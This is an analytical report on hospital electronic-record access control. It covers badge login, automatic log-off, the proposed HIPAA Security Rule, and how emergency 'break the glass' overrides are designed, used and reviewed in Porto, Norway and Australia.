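### Logging in with a badge

Badge-tap login makes logging in faster, so a short log-off timer disrupts work less. A clinician holds her identity card against a reader at the workstation to log in, and single sign-on software then logs her in to the record system and other programs without a separate password for each. Hospitals can ask for a PIN or password with the first tap of a shift and accept the card alone for some hours afterwards. A second tap locks the session.

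Some hospitals also run sessions on a central server. When a clinician taps her card at another workstation, her open charts move there from the first screen. This would have helped the gowned nurse, because logging in from surgery would have moved her forgotten session there instead of failing.

Assuming a tap takes ten seconds, the 90 logins in the dictation example would take 15 minutes instead of 90 minutes. The saving would disappear if the dictation system did not work with single sign-on, because the physician would still have to type his password. Companies that sell card readers have an interest in reporting large savings, so a hospital should measure its own login times on the wards where it plans to use the readers.

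A hospital that speeds up login can use the time saved to shorten the log-off timer. With a ten-second login and a two-minute timer, logging back in takes at most 65 minutes of a 14-hour day, less than the 76 minutes for a 30-second login and a five-minute timer. The shorter timer matters because badge-tap login still needs automatic log-off. A clinician who forgets to tap out leaves her session open, just as she would with a password.

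Single sign-on may also increase what an open session exposes. *Privacy Implications for Single Sign-on Authentication In a Hospital Environment* (Heckle and Lutters, 2007) reported several unanticipated privacy implications of single sign-on, based on fieldwork in a regional hospital. One likely problem is that a passer-by at an unattended workstation can open every program the clinician uses, including some that separate passwords would have protected. A session that follows the clinician between workstations creates another risk. If she taps in at the next bedside, the previous patient's chart may appear, and the next patient could read it or she could enter an order in it by mistake.

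### What the proposed HIPAA rule would change

Automatic log-off is still only "addressable" in US law, but HHS's proposed *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*, published on 6 January 2025, would make it mandatory.

The proposal's preamble, which the security vendor Ordr reprints, calls automatic log-off "an effective way to prevent unauthorized users" from reaching records on an unattended workstation, but the hospital with the styrofoam cups had automatic log-off too. Other parts of the proposal are more useful against workarounds. Hospitals would have to secure their workstations consistently, which might have prevented the problem Heckle saw, where the log-out keys worked on only some machines. They would also have to test certain controls, including encryption and system configuration, at least once a year. A similar test of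 log-off would reveal the cups if someone did it on the ward.

Hunton's *HHS Announces Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Update the HIPAA Security Rule* explains that the proposal would also require multi-factor authentication, with limited exceptions. Users would have to give two different kinds of proof of identity, such as a card and a PIN. HHS estimates that an information security analyst would need an average of 1.5 hours per organisation to introduce it, including half an hour to choose a product that does not disrupt or delay work. At $119.94 an hour, the one-time cost would be about $328 million across 1.8 million regulated organisations. Only 7,465 of those organisations are hospitals, so the average is a poor guide to the time they would need.

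The estimate also leaves out the time clinicians would spend on the second proof. If it added five seconds to each of the dictation physician's 90 logins, he would lose 7.5 minutes a day. After 12 working days, he alone would have lost as much time as HHS allows for the analyst. A hospital could avoid most of this by asking for the PIN only once per shift, if the final rule allows it.

HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The department had planned to publish the final rule in May 2026 but has moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the work from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports these changes and notes that such dates are only projections. The delay could mean that HHS is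 considering a narrower rule, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*, also a law firm commentary. The current Security Rule remains in effect until HHS finishes, as HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* confirms, so hospitals can still decide whether a timer is reasonable on a particular ward.

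## How an emergency override works

An emergency override begins when the system refuses a request from a clinician who has logged in. The clinician sees a warning and states a reason for the override, and a review follows, possibly weeks later.

Suppose our cardiology resident is on call one night when a patient on the psychiatric ward collapses. Some psychiatric drugs disturb the heart's rhythm, so she needs his medication list at once, but her role gives her access only to heart patients' records.

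### From the refused request to the review

Ordinary role-based access control can only grant or deny a request, so the resident would be refused. Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009), in *How to securely break into RBAC*, added a third option, "break the glass", for users who lack permission but may go ahead under set conditions. They were introducing it at a hospital in Portugal, where the law restricts genetic information to a small group of professionals.

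The third answer is useful only to staff who know they have it. Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, tested the record systems of four hospital trusts in April and May 2014. Its report *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* describes a nurse in Oslo who could override a block, though neither the nurse nor the managers of the section and the department knew this.

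The block can also leave sensitive information visible. In the trusts that used a record system called DIPS, staff could see every admission, clinic visit and referral a patient had ever had without opening the chart, and referrals often contained diagnoses. They could therefore find out whether a neighbour had seen a psychiatrist without using the override.

If access is still blocked, the resident next sees a warning. At São João hospital in Porto, a pop-up window explains the override, the law behind the restriction and the possible consequences. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, found that users outside the authorised group gave up at this window in 45% of their attempts between May 2009 and December 2012. The warning may not have deterred all of them, since 93% of those who gave up closed the browser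 instead of pressing the button for "I don't want to see this report". The researchers wondered whether users took the window for a mistake and restarted, or believed that closing it would leave no trace. The three people who overrode most often knew the window well, yet they still backed out of between 23% and 50% of their attempts. The log does not record whether the people who backed out had needed the report.

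The resident must then give a reason. All four Norwegian trusts offered a menu of reasons that staff said fitted their work poorly, and every system also accepted any word or single character. Porto required a reason too, yet six empty ones got through. The hospital's two fixed options were not much better than a blank:

- "I belong or should belong to the authorised group" covers both a false claim and a correct complaint that the list is out of date.
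- "I have urgency to see this report" does not explain what is urgent.

Some users gave the same reason repeatedly. Of the three heaviest users, one chose the first option for all 131 of their overrides, another chose urgency for 134 out of 137, and the third typed 124 times that they had requested the patient's test. The third user's reason is the most useful because a reviewer can check whether that doctor ordered that test, but has nothing to check "urgency" against.

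In Bergen and Tromsø, the menu of reasons depended on the user's role, and the chosen reason determined how much of the chart opened. This gives a user who wants the whole chart a motive to pick the reason that opens the most.

Some hospitals ask for the password again at this point. This stops a visitor from using somebody else's open session, but it doesn't stop someone with a borrowed password, who can enter it again.

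The chart then opens for a set time. If that time is short, the resident may have to override again later in the night for the same patient, and each repeat adds an entry for someone to review. If it is long, she can still read the patient's psychiatric notes after her part in his care has ended. An unattended screen is also a greater risk during this period, because it exposes a chart the hospital has chosen to block.

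The software may alert someone, perhaps by email, text message or phone call. An alert can stop misuse only if the recipient reacts before the user finishes reading the record, which is unlikely late at night. Its main benefit is that the review can start sooner, while people still remember what happened.

The software also writes a log entry. HL7 requires one only when an override succeeds, so a system that only met this requirement would not record the people who turned back at the warning. The Porto system did record them, so the researchers could count them. The Norwegian logs held the user, the time, the level of access, the type of document and the stated reason, but not whether the patient had collapsed, which a reviewer has to find in the chart.

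Review is the last step and the easiest to leave out, because care continues without it. The override looks the same to the resident whether or not anyone reads her entry. The four Norwegian trusts rarely checked their logs.

### Norway's three levels

The Porto prompt protects one type of document. Norway's hospitals instead graded access by the patient's connection to the user, and Riksrevisjonen describes three levels:

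| Level | Patients covered | Must the user give a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Patients in active treatment, as far as the user's role, department and tasks require | No |
| Actualised | Patients not yet admitted, admitted to another department, or discharged | Yes |
| Emergency-right | All patients, across physical medicine, psychiatry and addiction treatment | Yes |

The resident would need emergency-right access because the patient is in psychiatry. Actualised access is for ordinary work that normal access doesn't cover, such as reading the record of a patient who arrives tomorrow.

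The trusts used the access levels differently. Oslo and St. Olav's in Trondheim did not use emergency-right access. Bergen mostly gave it to doctors, while the University Hospital of North Norway in Tromsø also gave it to nurses, secretaries and care assistants. In the Oslo department that used DIPS, actualised access let staff open charts across the whole system, almost as emergency-right access would have, but the log recorded it as routine.

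Normal access also ended at different times, 14 days after discharge in Oslo, 30 days in Trondheim and Tromsø, and 60 days in Bergen. A doctor who checked a chart 20 days after discharge therefore had to state a reason in Oslo but not in Bergen. If Oslo logged more actualisations per patient than Bergen, the difference could come entirely from this setting rather than from staff behaviour.

The worst fault was in Tromsø, the only trust that drew a firm line between physical medicine and psychiatry. None of the roles the auditors examined there could cross that line with actualised access. But the auditors found in testing that after one employee gave a reason and actualised access to a chart, other staff on both sides of the line could read it for 24 hours through their normal access, without giving a reason. The log recorded which level of access each user relied on, so these visits would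 appear as normal access, and a reviewer who checked only overrides would miss them.

In Oslo, an actualisation lasted one hour. The Tromsø fault shows that an override's risk depends on how many people get access as well as how long it lasts. Opening a record to one doctor for 24 hours is a modest exposure, but opening it to every employee with normal access for that long could let hundreds of people read it.

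### Australia's legal test

Patients can restrict who sees their information in My Health Record, Australia's national electronic record, for example with an access code. An emergency override sets aside the patient's own decision, and the law defines when a clinician may use it. Haysom (2021), in *Are you using the My Health Record 'break glass' function appropriately?*, explains the rules to members of Avant, an Australian insurer that covers doctors against legal claims.

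A clinician may use the override if she reasonably believes there is a serious threat to the patient's life and she cannot obtain the patient's consent. She may also use it when the situation threatens public health and safety. Haysom gives the example of an unconscious patient brought in by ambulance after a car accident. The hospital knows his name from his driving licence but has no records for him, and he has restricted access to his national record. Using the override is appropriate because his life is at risk, he cannot consent, and his record is restricted.

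The answer can change if any of these facts is different. If the patient is awake and able to talk, the doctor has to ask him. If he never set a restriction, as most patients have not, the doctor can read the record without the override. Working in an emergency department does not by itself justify using the override, although staff there might reasonably assume that "emergency access" was meant for them.

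The test depends on what the clinician reasonably believed at the time, so it protects a doctor who feared a fatal bleed and turned out to be wrong. It also makes review harder, because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the doctor knew when she used the override, and her menu choice records very little of that.

An override lasts five days and does not show deleted information, hidden documents or the patient's personal notes. Each use automatically notifies the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the record. Anyone who knows of an improper use must report it to the agency and to the national privacy regulator, even if it was a mistake. These rules add a check from outside the hospital, which none of the Norwegian trusts had as a routine part of an override. But some clinicians who click the wrong button will prefer to say nothing, because they would have to report themselves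 for breaking the law.

### Sealed emergency accounts

All of these overrides fail if the clinician can't log in at all, for instance because her account does not exist yet. Some organisations keep special accounts with wide permissions for this situation. Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, list four steps for running them:

1. The organisation creates the accounts in advance, so that someone can think carefully about their permissions and logging.
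2. It distributes the login details in a form that staff can reach quickly, such as a printed page, a smart card or a token. Some keep a printout in a glass cabinet.
3. It monitors the accounts and may alert a security administrator when somebody uses one.
4. It cleans up after each use.

Cleaning up after an override matters because whoever read the printed password keeps access to everything the account can open until someone changes it and seals the new one. The organisation also has to test the accounts periodically. If a hospital's passwords expire automatically, the one in the cabinet could have stopped working months before anyone needs it.

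When someone uses a sealed account, the log records the account's name instead of the user's. The hospital therefore needs a second record of who used it, such as a signature on the envelope, and in a real emergency people may not complete that record.

Brucker and Petritsch also object that the accounts usually carry far more powerful rights than the task requires. A sealed account might have let the resident, who needed one medication list, read and change every chart in the hospital. They add that because the accounts sit outside the normal rules, nobody can easily work out in advance what the organisation's access policy as a whole allows.

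### Formal models of the override

Computer scientists have tried to define overrides precisely enough to build them into access control instead of adding them afterwards. Povey, who did some of the earliest work on this, began by observing that security systems manage the risk of granting access but rarely the risk of refusing it. Peisert and Bishop (2010) later argued more strongly, in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, that too little access amounts to a denial of service for people trying to do their jobs.

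*Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) divides user actions into legitimate, dangerous and questionable ones. The rules explicitly allow legitimate actions and explicitly forbid dangerous ones. Questionable actions need permissions the user doesn't normally have, but they may well be reasonable. Povey's example is an employee with a deadline who arrives early, finds the printer's configuration broken, and cannot find the system administrator. A conventional system would not let him fix it, but Povey's "optimistic" system would, and the administrator could check the change later and undo it if it was wrong.

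Povey says this assumes that users generally behave well, that they seldom need questionable actions, and that an administrator can repair any damage. To guarantee the last assumption, he requires every optimistic action to have a compensating action that returns the data to a valid state. He names health care as a setting where it may be better to work first and clean up later.

His guarantee fits changing a chart much better than reading one. If the resident enters a wrong dose, someone can correct it. If she reads about the patient's suicide attempt out of curiosity, a compensating action has no data to restore and can't make her forget what she read. Povey built his model to protect the integrity of data, meaning that nobody corrupts them. Applied to confidentiality, the model still provides an audit but no way to repair the harm. *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* (Stark,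 Gewald and colleagues, 2018) likewise says that the harm from misused health information can be serious and irreversible.

The model from the Portuguese project makes a smaller change. It keeps existing roles and permissions and alters only the part of the software that decides whether to grant a request, so a hospital can add the override without rebuilding its applications.

Brucker and Petritsch go further and allow several degrees of emergency. They treat a policy as a rule that determines which sequences of actions the system allows. Policy p refines policy q, written p ⊑ q, if everything p allows is also allowed by q, so that p is at least as strict. Call the everyday policy p_reg. The emergency levels are then all the policies that p_reg refines, apart from p_reg itself:

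L = { p : p_reg ⊑ p and p ≠ p_reg }

Each level is either active or inactive. If the everyday policy refuses a request, the software grants it only if an active level allows it. When several do, the software uses the one closest to the everyday policy. A level can also impose obligations, such as more detailed logging, whenever the software uses it to grant access.

A hospital might define a low level, under which doctors can read any chart in physical medicine, and a high level, under which they can read any chart. With only the low level active, the software refuses the resident's request for the psychiatric patient's chart. With both active, it grants the request under the high level and applies that level's obligations. If she asked for a kidney patient's chart instead, both levels would allow it, and the software would apply the low level's lighter obligations.

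The hospital must also decide who can activate a level, and Brucker and Petritsch provide a separate policy for this. This makes sense in disasters, which motivated their work. For example, a manager could activate the low level when a train crash fills the emergency department. It works less well when a single patient collapses at night, because the delay returns if the resident has to find a manager first. If the hospital keeps the high level active all the time, the levels no longer restrict anyone, leaving only a warning and a log entry.

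Under Brucker and Petritsch's rules, an override grants one request and leaves the everyday policy unchanged. The fault in Tromsø was that one employee's override effectively widened the everyday policy for everyone else, who did not have to state a reason. Brucker's group later developed a version of their model, Generic Break Glass, that can be added to many kinds of access control, according to the group's website, Logical Hacking.

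### When a user gains from overriding

None of these models predicts whether people will use an override honestly. *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) uses game theory to treat this as a question of incentives. In its scheme, called escalation, employees can take more access than they normally have, and the firm audits what they did. The firm also sets incentives so that employees serve its interests when they act in their own.

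Tuck School of Business' *A Longer Leash* traces their model to Johnson's month-long study of a large investment bank. It describes the model's lesson as a matter of management, and says the aim should be to facilitate access to information instead of limiting it.

A much simpler rule than theirs is enough to show the main difficulty. A user overrides when

V > E + r × F

where V is what the access is worth to the user, E is the effort of overriding, r is the chance that someone reviews the override, and F is the penalty if the reviewer finds it unjustified.

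If a hospital has 10,000 overrides a year and reviews 100 of them at random, r is 1%. The euro amounts here are invented. A curious employee would pay €100 to read a famous patient's chart, and the effort costs him €1. The penalty must then exceed €99 / 0.01, or €9,900, to stop him. It has to be this large because he will probably never face a review.

A large penalty can harm justified users only if reviewers make mistakes. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of unjustified overrides but wrongly reject 5% of justified ones, which is easy to do when the only evidence is the word "urgency". The penalty needed to stop the curious employee then rises to €12,375. A doctor with a good reason faces an expected penalty of 0.01 × 0.05 × €12,375, or about €6.19, on top of the €1 of effort.

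A penalty on this scale would not stop a doctor treating a cardiac arrest from using the override, because it would not outweigh the patient's life. But it would stop a doctor who wants to check an old discharge letter in case it mentions an allergy. The patient might benefit greatly, but the doctor gains only a little reassurance, worth perhaps €5, so she leaves the letter closed. Heavy penalties therefore discourage careful, less dramatic uses first.

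If the hospital raised the penalty further, to the loss of a job worth €50,000, it would not change the behavior of the curious employee, who has already stopped, but it would increase the doctor's expected penalty to €25.

Other changes work better. Assume that 500 of the 10,000 overrides are unjustified:

| What the hospital does | Penalty needed to stop the curious employee | Expected penalty for a justified user |
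|---|---|---|
| 100 random reviews | €12,375 | €6.19 |
| 1,000 random reviews | €1,238 | €6.19 |
| 100 random reviews, with 1% of justified uses wrongly rejected | €12,375 | €1.24 |
| 100 reviews, 80 of which fall on unjustified uses | €773 | €0.08 |

If reviewers check ten times as many overrides at random, the penalty can be one-tenth the size, but the doctor's expected penalty stays the same. She may still prefer the smaller, more likely penalty, since most people fear a small chance of ruin more than the average loss suggests. The reviews become fairer only when reviewers make fewer mistakes or get better at choosing which overrides to check.

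Random review can penalize more justified overrides than unjustified ones because justified overrides are much more common. Among 100 random reviews, about 95 fall on justified overrides, and reviewers wrongly reject 4.75 of them on average. They catch four of the five unjustified ones, so more than half of the penalties would go to people who had done nothing wrong. Stark and colleagues offer a method that sorts accesses into plausible and questionable ones, so that the hospital's data protection officer no longer has to check random samples.

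Adding friction is a cruder tool. Suppose that another password and a longer form raise the effort of overriding from €1 to €6. The curious employee still gains by overriding unless the penalty is high, but the doctor with the discharge letter gives up even if nobody would ever punish her. Friction can stop people whose idle curiosity is worth less than the trouble, which may include some of those who closed the window in Porto, but it can also stop a tired doctor who has a good reason.

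Zhao and Johnson's bank can give an employee who finds a profitable deal a share of the profit, which raises V for exactly the uses the bank wants. Hospitals lack this advantage because the benefit of a justified override goes to the patient. The doctor who reads the old letter and finds the allergy usually receives no reward beyond knowing that she was right to look.

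## How often overrides are used

Published counts of overrides are fairly good evidence that hospital staff use the function very often, weaker evidence that they use it in situations it isn't meant for, and almost no evidence that they read charts they have no reason to read. A privacy officer who finds thousands of overrides in her hospital's access log and concludes that staff overuse the function could mean any of these. A high count can easily look like evidence of snooping.

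### What counts as overuse

An override is frequent if it makes up a large share of something, such as all accesses, all patients or all staff. It is outside its purpose if the situation is not one for which the hospital or the law provides the function. It is unjustified if the user had no work-related need for the information she opened. These examples show how the descriptions come apart:

| What happens | Frequent | Outside its purpose | Unjustified |
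|---|---|---|---|
| After a train crash, a doctor opens 30 blocked charts in one night | Yes | No | No |
| A nurse opens the charts of tomorrow's patients every afternoon, using a function meant for emergencies | Yes | Yes | No |
| An employee opens his neighbour's psychiatric chart once | No | Yes | Yes |
| A doctor overrides once for an unconscious patient's medication list, then reads about his divorce | No | No | Yes, for the part about the divorce |

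A hospital can measure how often overrides are used from its access log alone, once it has decided what to compare them with. Judging why a user overrode a control also requires knowing what was happening at the time, including whether anything was blocking the chart. Whether the override was justified is the hardest to judge, because that may require the patient's chart, the duty roster and the user's explanation.

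A low number of overrides can reflect broad normal access rather than good control. A hospital could eliminate overrides by letting every employee open every chart, but an employee who wanted to read about a neighbour could then do so through normal access. Bergen's wide standing access in 2008 went some way in this direction. Comparing hospitals' override counts therefore makes little sense without also comparing how much access their roles allow.

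### A share of what?

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that combined role-based access control with exception functions for unexpected needs. They concluded that staff used these functions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. They also judged that auditing the log for misuse was not feasible, because it was so large and staff had picked predefined reasons or typed uninformative ones.

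Staff already used exceptions extensively in this system, so the result does not show what a typical hospital's log looks like, but it shows that an exception function can become a normal way of opening records. A count that includes a function meant for ordinary work, like Norway's "actualised" access, will be high even if emergencies are rare.

The review *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives figures for a Norwegian study that is probably the same one. Staff had opened about 50% of 100,000 patient records through "self-authorization", which the review treats as another name for breaking the glass. The review also gives a figure of 12,298 staff and a share of about 45% of users, but its wording is unclear. There are two ways to read it:

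- The hospital had 12,298 users, and about 5,500 of them used self-authorisation. Each of these opened at least nine records this way on average.
- 12,298 people used self-authorisation, out of about 27,300 users. Each opened at least four records on average.

On either reading, nearly half of the users used overrides, which supports Røstad and Edsberg's description of the practice as "widespread". The review doesn't give a time span for the figures, so it is harder to say how often these users did so. Nine records per person is about two a week if the log covers a month and less than one a month if it covers a year.

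The share of records with an exception can also be much higher than the share of accesses that are exceptions. Suppose staff open each record 20 times in total, and half of the records have one self-authorised access among the 20. Then 50% of records have an exception, but only 2.5% of accesses are exceptions. The share of accesses is the better guide to how often the access rules fail staff, while the share of records shows how likely it is that someone has used an exception on a given patient's chart.

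Even so, a reviewer who checked only one access per record, at five minutes each, would need about 4,200 hours to cover 50,000 records, which is more than two years of full-time work.

The choice of total matters even more in the Porto study, which covers only genetic reports. São João, Portugal's second-largest hospital, treats more than 5,300 patients a day. Its ethics commission and board decided which staff could open genetic reports directly. Between May 2009 and December 2012, other staff overrode the block 3,071 times, or about 70 times a month. Ferreira and colleagues report that staff open 1,525 reports of all kinds a day in the same record system, so the overrides made up roughly 0.2% of all reports opened.

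But authorised staff opened genetic reports only 567 times over the same period. People outside the group were therefore responsible for 84% of all openings, which means the list of authorised people covers only about one in six. Judging by the 0.2%, the override is a small matter for the hospital as a whole, but the 84% is the figure to use when deciding whether this block works as its designers intended.

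Australia's My Health Record is much larger and has far fewer overrides. In its audit of the system's introduction, the Australian National Audit Office found 205 uses of the emergency function in March 2019, about 0.1% of all accesses. Some 16,400 healthcare organisations were using the system, so there was one override for every 80 organisations that month. At that rate, an organisation would use the function about once in seven years on average. Use is probably uneven, since a large emergency department has more occasion for it than a village pharmacy, and many organisations must use it rarely or never.

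| System | Overrides | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian hospital | Records opened by self-authorisation | All 100,000 records | About 50% |
| Norwegian hospital | Staff who self-authorised | All users | About 45% |
| Porto | 70 a month | All reports opened | About 0.2% |
| Porto | 70 a month | Genetic reports opened | 84% |
| Australia | 205 in March 2019 | All accesses to the national record | About 0.1% |
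| Australia | 205 in March 2019 | Organisations using the record | 1 for every 80 |

These systems can't be fairly ranked, since the Norwegian function opened whole records across a hospital, the Porto one opened single documents, and the Australian one opened a summary that doctors consult alongside their own records. The Australian function also had far less to override, because only 27,215 records, about 0.1% of the total, had an access code in June 2019.

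None of these counts comes from a US hospital or is more recent than March 2019. US counts would need particular care because they could combine emergency overrides with the privacy prompt on employees' charts.

### Whether use is growing

Attempts to open genetic reports in Porto rose by 152% after the override was introduced, from 56 a month to 140, based on counts published by Ferreira and colleagues. Staff made 1,001 attempts in the 18 months from November 2007 to April 2009 and 6,175 in the 44 months from May 2009 to December 2012. The paper itself describes an increase of almost 200%, from around 55 a month to 144, but the figure of 144 would be right for 43 months.

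The number of attempts is also a poor measure of how much staff used the reports. Before May 2009 there was no warning, so every attempt succeeded. Afterwards, an attempt could also end with the user turning back. These are the monthly averages when the two outcomes are separated:

| Per month | November 2007 to April 2009 | May 2009 to December 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 55.6 | 140.3 | +152% |
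| Reports opened by the authorised group | 8.8 | 12.9 | +46% |
| Reports opened by others | 46.8 | 69.8 | +49% |
| Attempts given up at the warning | None possible | 57.7 | |

About two-thirds of the increase in attempts came from people who gave up at the warning. The number of reports that staff opened rose by only 49%. Some of those who gave up probably returned a moment later, as Ferreira and colleagues suspect the heaviest users did. The log counts an abandoned attempt followed by an override as two attempts, even if the same doctor wanted the same report.

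This also casts doubt on the researchers' statement that the override prevented 45% of unauthorised accesses. If the warning had turned away nearly half of the outsiders for good, their share of opened reports should have fallen, but it was 84% both before and after. Perhaps demand from outsiders grew much faster than demand from the authorised group, and the warning happened to cancel out the difference. A simpler explanation is that people who gave up tried again, which the hospital could check by counting how many of them opened the same report within the hour.

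The same problem affects another of the study's findings, that the authorised group's share of attempts fell from 16% to 9%. Ferreira and colleagues ask whether this means that the group's membership needs checking. Only outsiders can give up at the warning, so counting abandoned attempts lowers the authorised share. In both periods, the authorised group accounted for 16% of the reports that staff opened. Its membership may well have been out of date, but the fall is not evidence of that.

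Staff also had more reports to open. The hospital stored 2,875 genetic reports in the first period and had 7,774 available in the second. Whether use grew in proportion depends on which reports people read, and the table assumes that the 7,774 include the earlier 2,875:

| Measure | Before the override | After the override |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per month for every 1,000 stored reports | 19.3 | 18.1 |
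| Reports opened per month for every 1,000 stored reports | 19.3 | 10.6 |
| Reports opened for each newly added report | 0.35 | 0.74 |

If staff are as likely to open an old report as a new one, the number of stored reports is the right comparison. Attempts per report then barely changed, and actual openings fell by almost half. But a doctor who orders a genetic test may read the result once, when it arrives, and never again. In that case the number of new reports matters more, and openings per new report doubled. (If the 7,774 were all new, the last figure would be 0.47 instead of 0.74, which is still an increase.)

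I would give more weight to new reports as the explanation for the at least 525 overrides by doctors who said they had ordered the test.

 The hospital could settle the matter by comparing the date on which each report arrived with the date on which somebody opened it.

In 2012 the number of overrides with a typed reason fell by almost 60% compared with the two previous years. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that staff may have overridden only when they really needed to, switched to the menu options, or started getting the results from other programs or from paper. If they turned to other programs or paper, the hospital would have lost its record of who read the results while its override figures improved.

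In Australia, monthly overrides rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. Chance might move a monthly count of 80 by about 20 in either direction, so the increase is too large to be chance. But during those months the government was changing the record system from opt-in to opt-out, and by February 2019 nine in ten Australians had a record. More records and more users would produce more overrides even if each user behaved as before. The override rate would have stayed the same if total accesses had grown about 2.6 times. The audit office gives overrides as a share of accesses for only one point in time, so the two monthly counts don't show that clinicians became more inclined to use overrides.

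### Overrides outside their purpose

In the Australian audit, 8.2% of emergency overrides were on records where the patient had set advanced access controls, such as an access code. The audit office treats these as the cases in which staff used the function as intended. Emergency overrides made up about 0.1% of all accesses. The 8.2% figure does not measure how many overrides a reviewer found justified.

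If the 8.2% applies to March 2019, staff used the override that month on about 17 restricted records and about 188 records without restrictions. In those 188 cases, a clinician involved in the patient's care could have opened the record in the normal way. Using the override only added an entry to the agency's monitoring and a legal duty to explain the use. Nobody would do this to gain improper access, so misunderstanding is the most likely cause, and the audit office also concluded that providers needed more training. Staff will soon forget that training if their organisation encounters the function only once in several years, so it might be better for the software to offer the override only after a restriction has blocked the user.

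The audit office counts the 17 overrides on restricted records as intended use because the patients had set a restriction. Its test does not consider whether the patient's life was in danger. An employee who overrode his former wife's access code out of spite would pass, while a doctor who pressed the wrong button for a patient in front of her would fail. The 8.2% therefore measures whether staff understood the function and is very little evidence of whether they abused it.

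Overrides involved restricted records far more often than chance would predict. About 0.1% of records had an access code, but 8.2% of overrides were on records with advanced controls. Advanced controls include other settings besides the code, so the two groups do not match exactly. Some clinicians evidently used the override to get past a block. Patients who set restrictions still faced little risk of an override. At 17 overrides a month, staff would override fewer than 1% of the 27,215 records with a code in a year, even if every override were on a different one of those records.

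The audit office worked from the agency's documents and information and did not examine individual records, so it also could not check what had happened in any particular case.

In Porto, every override met a real block, so the Australian test would class all 3,071 as intended use. The hospital provided the function for emergencies and unexpected situations, however, and the stated reasons suggest that much of its use was neither. Grouping the menu choices with typed reasons of the same meaning gives this breakdown:

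| Stated reason | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent need to see the report | 1,229 | 40% |
| User belongs, or should belong, to the authorised group | 891 | 29% |
| User is the patient's doctor and requested the test | 525 | 17% |
| Studies of blood clotting disorders, pregnancy or infertility | 172 | 6% |
| Other typed reasons | 254 | 8% |

In 60% of overrides, users did not claim urgency. A doctor who reads the result of a clotting test she ordered is doing expected work, and needs an override only because the law reserves access for genetics specialists. Her override is probably justified, although the emergency function is not meant for it, and the same is true of the nurse who prepares for tomorrow's patients. Such reasons are mainly useful as hints about which access rules to change.

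The shares in the table also partly reflect the habits of a few people. The three heaviest users made 394 overrides, 13% of the total, and each gave the same reason almost every time. One accounts for 16% of the menu choices claiming membership of the authorised group, another for 11% of the claims of urgency, and the third for nearly a quarter of the overrides by users who typed that they had requested the test.

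"Heaviest" is a relative term here, since each of the three overrode only about three times a month. Ferreira and colleagues compare 2009 and 2010 with 2011 and 2012, but the override did not exist until May 2009, so the first period is four months shorter. Monthly rates correct for this:

| User's usual reason | May 2009 to December 2010 | 2011 and 2012 | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
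| Urgency | 47 overrides, 2.4 a month | 90 overrides, 3.8 a month | +60% |
| Belongs to the authorised group | 67 overrides, 3.4 a month | 64 overrides, 2.7 a month | −20% |
| Requested the test | 73 overrides, 3.7 a month | 53 overrides, 2.2 a month | −40% |

The researchers say that the first user's overrides rose by almost 100% and the other two users' overrides declined slightly. Measured per month, the rise is smaller and the declines are larger. Together, the three users overrode access controls slightly less often in the second period than in the first.

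The most informative of the three users always claimed to belong to the authorised group. Either the hospital left a legitimate user off its list for more than three years, or it let someone make the same false claim throughout. The hospital had the information it needed to find out which, but the number of overrides would be the same in either case.

### How many overrides are unjustified

None of these studies counted unjustified overrides. In Porto, the easiest overrides to check are the 697 in which users said they had requested the test or named a clinical study, because the hospital can compare them with its test orders. Even if all those claims were true, they would justify only 23% of the overrides. In another 69%, users cited urgency or membership, claims too vague to show whether the override was justified.

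The Australian agency asked healthcare organisations for a written explanation of each override. Some never replied, and some replies pointed to a possible breach of the law, but the audit office does not give a number for either. The number of replies pointing to a possible breach would have been the closest thing to a count of unjustified use in a national system.

Frequent use of overrides is not reliable evidence of abuse, because total use can rise while the unjustified share falls. Suppose a hospital's staff override access controls 1,000 times a year for good reasons and 50 times out of curiosity, so about 4.8% of overrides are unjustified. The hospital then narrows the access each role has by default, and justified overrides rise to 10,000 while the curious ones stay at 50. The total is now almost ten times as high and the unjustified share has fallen to 0.5%, but the number of privacy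 breaches is the same. Someone who checked 100 overrides at random would have found about five unjustified ones before the change and would probably find none after it.

The number of overrides made out of curiosity would rise too. Some employees who used to snoop through their broad normal access would now have to override a block, and those who did would appear in the override log for the first time. Suppose that 200 such cases a year had gone unnoticed. If the block prevented half of them and the rest became overrides, unjustified overrides would rise from 50 to 150 a year, while improper reading as a whole would fall by 40%, from 250 cases to 150. A manager who looked only at the override log would think that snooping had tripled.

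## Reviewing overrides after the event

A hospital cannot identify unjustified overrides from a count alone. Someone has to examine individual cases, and an override is acceptable only on the assumption that someone will. If nobody does, anyone with an override button can open any chart behind it at any time with a few clicks.

Review can't undo an improper reading of a record, so it protects patients mainly by changing how staff behave when they expect to be checked. They stop expecting it once they notice that nobody ever asks about their overrides.

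### Norway: written procedures and few checks

Norwegian regulations in 2014 required hospitals to log access but left them to decide how to use the logs. Riksrevisjonen compared what the four hospital trusts had planned with what they did:

| Trust | Written procedure for log checks | What the trust reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | None | Half-yearly reviews of prominent people's logs, plus checks when a patient suspected something |
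| Bergen | The person responsible for a patient's record orders the log when treatment ends or on suspicion | Monthly review of emergency-right access, other checks sporadically |
| St. Olavs (Trondheim) | Quarterly checks, organised by heads of department | About ten checks a year, by its own estimate |
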